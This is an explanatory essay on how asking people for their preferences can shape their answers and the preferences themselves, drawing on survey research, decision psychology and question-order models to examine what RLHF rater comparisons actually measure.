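# How Asking People for Their Preferences Changes Those Preferences

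## What it means for a question to change a preference

Preference elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or show what they prefer, such as a rating, a choice, a survey question or an interview. Economists, pollsters and market researchers have long depended on it. AI developers now do too, paying people to compare chatbots' answers and training the chatbots on the results. A large body of work in psychology and survey research gives reasons to doubt the usual assumption that a preference exists before the question and is unchanged after it. The wording or layout of a question can shift the answer, and being asked can lead people to form a preference they did not have or change one they did.

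A rater is a person who judges material such as the outputs of an AI model. She might read a message from a user who wants to tell a friend that the friend's business plan is weak, followed by two answers. Answer A starts with some praise and comes to the problems slowly, while answer B lists the five worst problems. She clicks A and types "honest but kinder". By evening she has done the same for two hundred pairs of answers.

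Real work looks much like this. The *Data Annotation Specialist* listing from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers contractors 30 Canadian dollars an hour to complete comparison tasks and write "clear justifications" for their judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. More than 6,400 raters marked how much better one answer was than the other and defended the choice in 10 to 50 words.

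Whether two hundred comparisons a day is realistic depends on the material. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The average comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, so two hundred would take about a quarter of an hour. But in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared pairs of stories at a median of 5.2 minutes a pair, and the quickest rater's median was 108 seconds. Two hundred pairs would take more than seventeen hours at the overall median and six hours at the quickest rater's pace. Someone who compares two hundred pairs of long answers in a day is probably skimming.

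She may have clicked A even though she likes B better, perhaps because the instructions told her to put tone first, or because A was on the left and she was in a hurry. With other instructions or another layout, she would have clicked B. In that case, the instructions or layout changed her answer but not her preference, which is an instrument effect.

She may instead never have thought about how a chatbot should deliver bad news until she read the two answers side by side. In that case, she noticed the tone because it was the most obvious difference between them, and she formed a view based on it. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. She may well hold it sincerely, even though she didn't have it beforehand.

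Or she may have liked blunt answers before she began the task, and stopped liking them as she picked gentle ones and wrote reasons for her choices. If she still wants gentle answers from a chatbot at home a month later, the task has changed a preference she already had.

Measurement reactivity, in the strict sense, means that measuring something changes it. This includes questions that lead people to form a preference or alter one they already have. If a question shifts only the answer, the preference is measured inaccurately but stays the same. *Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2023), a philosophical essay on observer effects, also distinguishes measurements that alter the phenomenon from those that affect only the data. Its example of the second kind is a survey respondent who lies, since the lie doesn't change their opinion. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French,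 Miles and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more broadly, to include changes in people's behavior, in their emotions and in "the data they provide about themselves".

The narrow sense is worth keeping because a shifted answer and a changed preference need different remedies. A better layout can correct a shifted answer because the rater still holds the underlying preference, but it can't restore the preference a rater held before the task altered it. If the task created the preference, there is no earlier one to restore.

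All of these histories leave the same entry, A, in the database. Her written reason is only limited evidence of which one occurred. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some raters' choices before asking for an explanation, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A bigger problem is that a single observation can't be compared with anything. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a classic text on study design, Campbell and Stanley write X for an event that may cause a change and O for an observation. They considered a study with one X followed by one O, and no comparison group, to be "of almost no scientific value". A rating task is even harder to interpret, because the question is both the X and the O. To separate the two, a researcher needs at least one more observation: the same pair with the layout reversed, the same question some weeks later, or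 a similar person who never did the task.

Campbell and Stanley also distinguish "testing", the effect of taking one test on the scores of the next, from "instrumentation", a change in the measuring device or in the people who do the scoring. A rater whose standards shift during the day fits either category. A developer who wants to know which answer is better is using her as a measuring instrument, so the shift is a loss of calibration, but for someone studying what people value, it is a change in the person being measured. Papers on "noise" in preference data are easier to follow with both interpretations in mind.

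### From a click to a trained model

Developers use these clicks in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict raters' judgments, scores highly. Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form of RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied it to a language model already trained on answers written by people to create InstructGPT.

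First the model generates options. OpenAI's raters saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, developers generally want the options to come from the model they are training or a closely related one. Raters choose only among the answers they are given, so the winning answer is better only than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

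Raters then compare the answers. Ranking four yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields thirty-six, but all thirty-six come from one person in one sitting. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In many interfaces, raters also say how much better the preferred answer is, but developers usually reduce the reply to a winner and a loser before training on it.

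Next, developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until the answers raters picked tend to get higher numbers than the answers raters rejected.

Last, they train the chatbot on those numbers. It writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used some 31,000 prompts at this stage without a single human label. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and go round again, but within a round the raters' influence ends with the reward model. (What distorted labels do to the finished chatbot is a question for training experiments.)

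The bridge from clicks to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. On the right, $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores of the two answers, on a scale that has no units, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea, in which each answer has a positive strength and A wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as $e^u$ and dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by $e^{u_A}$ gives the formula. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

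Suppose the gentle answer A has a score of 2 and the blunt answer B has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 1/1.37, which is about 0.73. About 73 out of 100 raters should therefore pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give an even split, and a difference of 3 gives a split of about 95 to 5.

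Developers use the formula in reverse, to infer the scores from the picks. If 73 raters in a hundred pick A, the difference in scores that fits best is about 1. The result is the same whether the raters arrived with a mild liking for gentle answers, arrived indifferent and favored tone because of the instructions, had no view and formed one while reading, or arrived liking B and changed their minds over a day of rating. The formula, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", has one $u$ for each answer and no term for when or how anyone asked.

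The formula does allow for some error, since it treats disagreement between raters, or wavering by one rater, as chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random clicks. Random clicks favor neither side, so with enough labels they stop affecting which answer comes out ahead, but a consistent push toward one answer does not average out in this way.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show what goes wrong by adding a term for the rater's state at the time, such as strain or distress. The labels then reflect an average over states. Suppose a rater does half her work in the morning, when A leads B by 1, and half in the late afternoon, when she has no preference. She picks A 73% of the time in the morning and 50% in the late afternoon, or just under 62% overall. The difference that fits the overall rate is about 0.47,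 which is wrong for both times of day. If bad states are common and push judgments in one direction, collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the bias. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it on raters.

### What an unbiased reading would require

Human feedback is an unbiased measure of what people prefer only if a preference exists, the task measures it without systematic error, and the task doesn't change it. "Unbiased" has its statistical meaning here, so individual answers may be quite unreliable as long as their errors average out.

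Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes, without saying so, that raters have a preference and that the rating task validly captures it. When one answer is clearly better than the other, they think raters plausibly do have a stable preference and the task plausibly captures it. They doubt the assumptions for judgments about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, because a rater may have no settled view and still have to choose. A choice made by someone with no view is called a non-attitude.

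A rating can fail to capture a preference even when the preference is solid, and the cause can be hard to identify. Wang and colleagues found almost no lean toward the first or second answer on the screen, with an average rating of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. But raters from one contractor mostly gave firm judgments, with peaks near −2 and 2, while raters from another, who handled the prompts in languages other than English, hedged, with a peak near 0. Two explanations fit the data. The first firm may have trained its raters to be decisive, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less.

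High agreement among raters also does not show that the question left their preferences unchanged, because instructions that push everyone toward the gentle answer raise agreement. Agreement was very high in HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to their filtering. They kept only the three judgments on each item that agreed most with one another and discarded items where even those three were far apart.

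The requirement that the task leave the preference alone comes from research on reactivity. It matters because the developer wants to serve many users who have not spent the day comparing answers. If rating has changed what the rater likes, and her later clicks record her new liking faithfully, then the labels are accurate about her but may not describe those users. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. Some changes may be improvements. A person who has compared two hundred answers may catch mistakes that a casual user would miss, and a developer could reasonably want her judgment for that reason. But the developer is then relying on her expertise rather than measuring what people already value.

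Each requirement needs a different kind of study. To find out whether a preference exists, researchers ask about things people are unlikely to have a view on, or ask the same person the same question twice. To test capture, they keep the content fixed and vary the wording, the order or a suggested answer that people see beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency has limits as evidence. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every such check, but their ratings will measure something other than what the developer intended.

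It is harder to establish whether the task changes people. In laboratory experiments, people choose, or explain a choice, and researchers then measure their liking again. Researchers also study long rating sessions to see whether people's standards shift as they make more judgments. The cleanest evidence comes from randomized trials in which one group answers questions and another does not. French and colleagues describe a demanding version, the Solomon four-group design, which randomizes people to a treatment or no treatment and also to an initial assessment or none, so that researchers can measure the effect of the assessment separately. They add that in health trials the resulting bias is often small enough to ignore, so the size of an effect matters as much as whether it exists.

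Audits of existing preference data can provide some evidence of whether raters had a preference and whether their answers captured it, though the same rater seldom judges the same output twice in the common datasets. They provide only weak evidence of whether rating changed preferences, because everyone in such a dataset did the rating and there is no comparison group. Some trials deliberately try to shape preferences by training raters or redesigning the question, and so measure how far the method of asking can change the answers. In training experiments, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels and measure the effect on the reward model and on the chatbot trained on it.

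## Theories of where answers come from

A rater who picks the gentler of two answers on Monday may pick the blunter one when shown the same pair on Friday. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have proposed several explanations for this inconsistency. They disagree about what, if anything, the rater had in mind before she was first asked, and therefore about what would happen if she were asked repeatedly.

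The most familiar explanation is retrieval, in which a person looks up a preference stored in memory and reports it, with occasional mistakes. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe this as the standard view in opinion research, though they reject it. On this view, people have stable "true attitudes", and vague questions make their reports fluctuate. Repeated answers should then scatter around a fixed point, and the average of enough answers should approach it. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this account well. Zaller and Feldman objected that "error" typically made up half or more of the variance in answers to attitude questions, and that nobody had explained what the error consisted of.

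The psychologists Hastie and Park argued more specifically that people keep a running judgment, update it as they learn things, and later recall the judgment without the reasons for it. Zaller and Feldman thought this must happen to some extent, but knew of no evidence for it in opinions about policies, as opposed to opinions about people.

Philip Converse gave a bleaker explanation in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), based on interviews with the same Americans over four years. On any given issue, he argued, some people have a firm opinion and repeat it, while many others have none and politely pick an option more or less at random. Asking again changes neither group, and averaging a hundred answers from someone in the second group would not reveal an opinion. The same person might have settled views on race and none on foreign aid, and a rater could likewise have firm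 views about medical accuracy and none about tone. In *Belief systems today* (2006), a review of later research, Kinder argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes.

### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman thought Converse had mistaken ambivalence for a lack of opinions. They proposed that most people hold reasons, which they call considerations, on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, a person averages whichever considerations happen to be in mind, which depends on chance and recent thoughts. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject and has to answer quickly may think of only one.

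One survey respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Under Converse's theory, this reversal would be a sign of a non-attitude, yet the teacher argued with feeling both times.

Asking twice can make it hard to tell a person with mixed considerations from a person with no view. Suppose a rater holds ten considerations about gentle answers, six in favor and four against. Each time someone asks, one of the ten comes to mind at random and she answers accordingly. She says yes twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and no twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so she repeats her answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a person with no view who tosses a coin.

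Suppose a person choosing between two options would pick one of them 60% of the time. If her answers were independent, two of them would match 52% of the time. A researcher would need about 2,500 pairs of answers to tell that rate from the 50% expected of an even split, at the usual standard of two standard errors. Counting how often she picks each option would reveal the same lean with about 100 answers. But nobody can ask a person the same question a hundred times and get independent answers.

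Her consistency also depends on how much she thinks, even when her considerations stay the same. If three different considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, she favors gentleness two times in three and gives the same answer again 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random answers. If she considers all ten, she favors gentleness every time.

Test-retest consistency alone, then, cannot distinguish a person with mixed views from a person with none. Interviewing a whole population a third time may not help either. For example, it would not distinguish a population in which everyone is ambivalent from one of the kind Converse described. In the ambivalent population, half the people hold eight considerations in favor and two against, and the other half hold the reverse. In Converse's, 36% have firm opinions, equally divided between the two sides, and 64% choose a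 side at random with equal odds.

| Share giving the same answer every time | Everyone ambivalent | Firm opinions and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews | 68% | 68% |
| Three interviews | 52% | 52% |
| Four interviews | 41% | 44% |

The two populations produce exactly the same data over three interviews. Their data differ slightly at the fourth, but this difference would disappear among people who remembered what they said last time.

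The difference between a coin-tosser and an ambivalent rater matters for cleaning preference data, because only the ambivalent rater's labels carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues list low test-retest reliability as a sign of a non-attitude and suggest excluding such responses or giving them less weight. They also ask whether the content gives anyone a plausible basis for a preference, and they accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But that rater would repeat her choice only 62.5% of the time, so a filter based on repetition alone could easily discard her labels.

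Zaller and Feldman tried to get around the problem by asking people what they were thinking. In 1987, interviewers asked 457 Americans three policy questions, then interviewed 360 of them again a month later. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. Depending on the issue, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favored one side took the same side both times, compared with 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly split. This is close to what the theory predicts, but the evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 people each, and people who have just given an answer may produce reasons to match it. The other half discussed each issue before answering, and the pattern was weaker. Between 73% and 88% of those with consistent remarks took the same side both times, compared with 54% to 63% of those with evenly split remarks. Zaller and Feldman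 attributed the weaker results mainly to errors in classifying the remarks.

Another of their predictions failed. If answers are unstable because people search their memories hastily, making people think first should make their answers more stable. But respondents who knew little about politics were, if anything, less consistent after discussing the issue, and there was no overall gain in stability. The comparison is imperfect because only the other half of the sample had an explicit option to decline the question, so many people without views dropped out of that half. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, had also found only modest support for the idea that spelling out the arguments in a question makes answers more stable.

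The theory handles the effects of context better. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. A sampling account explains this easily, since the earlier question brings fairness to mind. It also predicts that ambivalent people will shift most, as Tourangeau and colleagues found. People with mixed feelings about an issue they considered important shifted by 19 percentage points on average, and other people did not shift.

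### Preferences put together on the spot

The sampling account still treats a person's stock of considerations as fixed. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that preferences also come partly from the method of asking. Slovic illustrates the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence favors the third umpire's view.

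His main evidence is the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players chose each about equally often, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

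People would not reverse their preferences this way if they simply read their answers off a stored ranking. Slovic argues that a task draws attention to whatever resembles the response it calls for. When people set a price in money, they start from the money they could win and adjust downward, usually too little. When the prizes were things like movie passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

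Asking people to choose between options also biases their answers. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive program. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose, partly because that makes the choice easy to justify. A developer who collects pairwise comparisons may therefore get a different ranking from one who asks the same raters for scores, even if every rater is careful and sincere.

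In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), Payne, Bettman and Johnson describe how people construct preferences. A person has several strategies and picks one by trading effort against accuracy. A rater with ten minutes might weigh every merit of two long answers, but with thirty seconds she might compare them on accuracy alone or reject any that fails a minimum standard. The theory predicts that if the layout, time limit and type of response stay the same, she will tend to use the same strategy and repeat her answer. If any of these changes, her answer may change too. High consistency under fixed conditions is therefore not evidence that she would express the same preference in a different interface.

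How much people construct their preferences must also depend on the subject. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Fischhoff described a range of positions between two extremes. At one extreme, people have articulated values, meaning a ready answer to almost any question about what they want. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what those imply for everything else. People are more likely to have ready answers on matters that are familiar, personally important and widely discussed, with few consequences to weigh. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic take the second position on unfamiliar questions, writing that people "must construct specific preferences from more basic values".

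If an interviewer assumes people have ready answers when they don't, she records half-finished thoughts as considered views. If she tries to help by explaining the issue and listing arguments, she may give them a view they didn't have. On Fischhoff's account, people who are asked repeatedly should give steady answers about coffee but unsteady ones about questions such as how frank a chatbot should be with a grieving user, unless they have had a chance to work the matter out.

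*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns the idea into a formal model of a shopper and an AI assistant. The shopper starts with preferences about only some features of a product and gains others by seeing examples or hearing explanations. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone needed help with at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. They could then answer, but this doesn't show that they had found out what they wanted. The model also assumes that a preference doesn't change once formed. Saracay and colleagues call this a simplification, and it is the point that theories of construction cover least.

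### Practice, or an echo of the first answer

Economists did not easily give up the idea that preferences are stored. Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals with experiments that used real incentives and controlled for a list of possible flaws, but the reversals still occurred. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

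Plott (1996) built his discovered preference hypothesis around results of this sort. He argued that people have stable preferences but must discover them through reflection and practice. At first they act on impulse and are easily swayed by how a choice is presented. With experience and incentives to choose well, their choices become consistent. Eventually they also consider how other people will choose. On this view, an inexperienced person's reversals are mistakes about her own preferences, just as a novice's wine ratings might be mistakes about which wines she enjoys.

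Plott's hypothesis predicts that answers will settle, but they can settle for other reasons. Traders who lose money by being inconsistent learn to be consistent, whether or not they have learned what they like. Most rating tasks also lack the feedback that the hypothesis needs, because the rater never experiences the consequences of the answer she picked.

People's memory of their earlier answers could also shape their later ones. Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, proposed that a question can create a belief, attitude or intention that the person did not previously have. The person will then use that answer for the next question if it comes to mind and seems a better guide than anything else that does. So a rater who has just clicked A and typed "honest but kinder" could use that judgment when rating another blunt answer. Menon and Raghubir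 (2003) argue that coming to mind may be enough. In their studies, people's judgments reflected how easily they could recall examples, even after the researchers had discredited that ease as a source of information.

Researchers usually take agreement between related answers as evidence that their questions measure something real, but the questionnaire itself may have produced the agreement. This problem is called "self-generated validity." *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz, 2005) estimated the size of this effect outside the laboratory. Across three field studies, the correlation between consumers' underlying intentions and their purchases was 58% greater among people who had taken a survey than among similar people who had not. A company that surveyed its customers and then checked their purchases would therefore overestimate how well intentions predict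 behavior in people it had not surveyed.

### A formal theory of question order

Feldman and Lynch described in words how one answer shapes the next, and Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and Busemeyer (2014) offered an equation for it in *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*. They borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for quantum measurement because, in that mathematics, measuring something changes it. They did not claim that anything quantum happens in the brain.

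The rater's state of mind can be modeled as an arrow of length one. Each question has a "yes" direction and, at right angles to it, a "no" direction. The chance that she says yes is the squared cosine of the angle between her arrow and the yes direction. Once she answers, her arrow turns to point in the direction of her answer, and her chance of saying yes to the next question depends on that new direction.

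Suppose a rater is asked whether a chatbot's answer is kind and whether it is useful, and the yes directions for the two questions are 30 degrees apart. Her arrow starts 30 degrees from "useful" and 60 degrees from "kind". She calls the answer kind 25% of the time if that question comes first and 62.5% of the time if it comes second. She calls it useful 75% of the time if that question comes first and 37.5% of the time if it comes second. These order effects are very large, but the chance that she gives one yes and one no is 25% in both orders. Her first reply always leaves her arrow 30 degrees from the matching reply to the other question, so the two replies match 75% of the time.

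That is a simple case of a general prediction, known as the QQ equality (for "quantum question"):

$$p(A_{yes}B_{no}) + p(A_{no}B_{yes}) = p(B_{yes}A_{no}) + p(B_{no}A_{yes})$$

The left side is the share of people who give different answers to the two questions when A comes first, and the right side is the share when B does. To derive it, write $A$ and $B$ for the matrices that project the arrow onto the two yes directions, and $1-A$ and $1-B$ for the no directions. When A comes first, the probability of two matching answers depends on

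$$ABA + (1-A)(1-B)(1-A) = 1 - A - B + AB + BA$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two answers are equally likely to match whichever question is asked first. This equality has no adjustable parameters, so the data could easily have refuted it.

Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues tested the rule against two laboratory experiments and 70 national surveys in the United States that had varied the order of two questions, most of them with more than 1,000 respondents, and it held closely. In a 1997 Gallup poll, about 53% of people who gave a clear answer called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 59% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure fell from 76% when he came first to 67% after Clinton. But the share who called one man honest and the other not was 22% in either order, as the rule predicts. An earlier paper by Wang and Busemeyer reported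 a poll about two baseball players that did not fit the rule. Interviewers in that poll had read out background information on the players, and the model does not cover new information given between questions.

Critics mostly accept the pattern but dispute the explanation. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) showed that models using ordinary probability can also satisfy the equality. In the simplest such model, everyone has fixed opinions on both questions, but some people, say a fifth, repeat their first answer when asked the second question, whatever their opinions. The share of people giving different answers is then four-fifths of the share whose opinions differ, in both orders, so the equality holds exactly even though nobody's opinion has changed. The equality therefore cannot show whether answering a question changes a preference or only the next answer.

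The theory also has internal problems. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) pointed out that in its simplest version, with a single direction for each answer, a yes to B after a yes to A should be as likely as a yes to A after a yes to B. In the Gallup poll, about 92% of those who had just called Clinton honest said the same of Gore, but only 74% of those who had just called Gore honest said the same of Clinton. Versions with more dimensions avoid this prediction, but have the drawback of being more flexible. Busemeyer himself, with Khrennikov and others (2014), raised a different problem. If someone answers A, then B, then A again, common sense suggests she will usually repeat her first answer. But in the example above, the question about usefulness would turn her arrow, so she would repeat her verdict on kindness only 62.5% of the time.

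### What each theory predicts about asking again

| Theory | Do answers settle with practice? | Do they follow the latest cue? | Does asking change the preference for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored preference | No, they scatter around a fixed point | No | No |
| Non-attitudes (Converse) | No, firm answers stay firm and the rest stay random | No | No |
| Mixed considerations (Zaller and Feldman) | Only if more considerations come to mind | Yes, especially among the ambivalent | No, the mix stays the same |
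| Construction (Slovic; Payne, Bettman and Johnson) | While the task stays the same | Yes, including cues in the task itself | Left open |
| Basic values (Fischhoff) | If people get to work out what they want | Yes, on unfamiliar questions | Possibly, if the help plants a view |
| Self-generated validity (Feldman and Lynch) | Yes, while people remember their earlier answers | Yes, above all their own last answer | It can, where no view existed before |
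| Discovered preference (Plott) | Yes, given feedback and incentives | Only at first | No, people learn what they already preferred |
| Question-order model (Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues) | No | Yes, the last question answered | Only until another question moves it |

If a rater's answers settle during the first week, that is consistent with both Plott's theory and Feldman and Lynch's. To test between them, a researcher could start two similar groups of raters on different material. For example, one group could see mostly pairs in which the gentle answer is plainly better, and the other mostly pairs in which the blunt answer is. Both groups would then rate the same mixed material for a long time. If Plott is right and people are discovering preferences they already had, the two groups' answers should converge. If Feldman and Lynch are right and people are building on their own first answers,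 each group should settle near where it started. A developer who discards the first day's labels as warm-up is right to do so if raters are discovering their preferences, but if they are building on earlier answers, the discarded labels are the ones those answers had influenced least.

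## Surveys that ask about things people have no view on

Converse's claim that many people answer political questions more or less at random came from a panel, a survey that returns to the same people. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a national sample of 1,929 adults before the 1956 presidential election and went back with the same policy questions in 1958 and 1960. One item was the statement that the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen. Interviewers made it easy to give no opinion by first saying that they didn't expect everyone to have one on everything, as Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate.

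On a typical item, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected by chance. The correlations between answers two years apart were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Party loyalty was far more stable, and so were the policy answers of people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview.

People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. On this model, if 13 people in 20 take the same side twice, six have fixed opinions and 14 toss a coin, with seven of the 14 repeating their answer by chance. More than half of the people who look consistent would then have no opinion.

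Converse tested the model on the item about power and housing. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers should have been uncorrelated. Those who hadn't switched were a mixture, in known proportions, of people with firm opinions and people who had given the same random answer twice, which implied a correlation of 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for the rest. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this item. The other items fit less well, and he supposed that a few people had really changed their minds on those.

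The fit is impressive, but a public in which everyone is ambivalent can give exactly the same answers over three interviews, as the example of the two populations showed. Converse considered people with mixed leanings and concluded that the data could be explained without them, but that doesn't show that they don't exist.

### Bad questions or absent opinions

Other researchers reanalyzed the same interviews and blamed the questions. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that answers can vary around a stable attitude. In 1975, Christopher Achen wrote that measurement error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". In 1979, Robert Erikson also rejected a literal reading of Converse's two-group model.

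They suppose that everyone has a fixed attitude, and that each answer equals that attitude plus a fresh random error because the question is vague. If differences in attitude account for 40% of the variance in answers, the correlation between answers in any two interviews is 0.4, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. A public with stable opinions would therefore produce Converse's most striking pattern if it were asked vague questions.

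Converse replied that the same team had written questions on other subjects that people answered consistently, and that his own policy questions worked well enough for people who cared about the issue. In his model, the same question was perfectly reliable for one group and totally unreliable for another, so he argued that reliability could not depend on the question alone. He also argued that members of Congress would have been far more consistent, at about 18 in 20. Smith notes, however, that Converse had no repeated interviews with American politicians and had asked them differently worded questions.

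Smith thought both sides distinguished too sharply between having an opinion and having none. People can also have weak opinions, confused ones, or sincere reactions that they have for the first time when asked. The dispute still matters in practice. If a rater's answers vary because "helpful" is a vague word, a developer can define it. But if they vary because she doesn't care which of two summaries is better, the developer may get more consistent answers from a clearer definition without learning anything about what she values.

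### Laws that do not exist

A researcher can avoid much of this argument by asking about something nobody could have an opinion on. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The act did not exist, but 33% took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019).

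Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did much the same with a national sample, using two real but very obscure pieces of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. Between 26% and 31% offered an opinion. In both studies the share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say that they had none. (Schuman and Presser also looked into an older and more dramatic figure, that 70% of the public had taken a position on a "Metallic Metals Act", and found it apocryphal.)

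Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith) used the method in Britain in *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010). In August 2006, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed people face to face in 210 parliamentary constituencies. Interviewers told them that Parliament was considering either a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, both invented, and asked how far they supported or opposed it. The response card had no "don't know" option, but it did have a middle one, "neither support nor oppose". Only 15% took a side on the first bill and 11% on the second, while between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle option. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many chose it to register uncertainty without admitting ignorance. If so, the British figures are closer to the American figures of about one in ten than to those of about a third.

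The polling company YouGov later repeated the original question in Britain. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that 9% wanted the act repealed, 9% did not want it repealed, and men were twice as likely as women to have an opinion.

People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on the invented British bills. This link was stronger when the question about interest came first, although the difference was clear only for the agricultural bill. Having just claimed to follow politics, people may have found it awkward to admit that they had never heard of a bill. People who scored higher on a short politics quiz gave fewer such opinions, but this result was also clear only for the agricultural bill. Willingness to answer was therefore related to claimed interest as well as to knowledge. A developer who picks raters for their declared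 interest in a subject may also collect opinions on things the raters know nothing about.

### Guessing what the question means

These people don't seem to have answered at random, since random answers would have split about evenly and been unrelated to their other views. Nearly two-thirds of Schuman and Presser's respondents with an opinion favored the Agricultural Trade Act. In Britain, supporters of the invented Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents two to one, and Labour voters favored the agricultural bill more than others did. Sturgis and Smith think many respondents took the agricultural bill to be about aid and debt in poor countries, which were in the news at the time.

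Smith presents the respondent's reasoning as a syllogism: I support programs to curb inflation, the Monetary Control Act is a program to curb inflation, and therefore I support the Monetary Control Act. The second premise is false, because the act actually dealt with bank regulation. In this explanation, which survey researchers call imputed meaning, the respondent guesses what the question is about and gives a sensible answer based on that guess.

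Her answer then reflects her real attitude to inflation, so it isn't random, but it isn't a view on the act either. Smith expected such answers to correlate with people's other opinions and to show some consistency over time. Repeating the question may therefore fail to screen out non-attitudes, since a person who reads "monetary control" as fighting inflation may well read it the same way next year. Similarly, a rater who has to say which of two answers about an unfamiliar foreign dispute is more neutral might pick the one that sounds more like her usual newspaper every time, without having any view on how a chatbot should handle the dispute.

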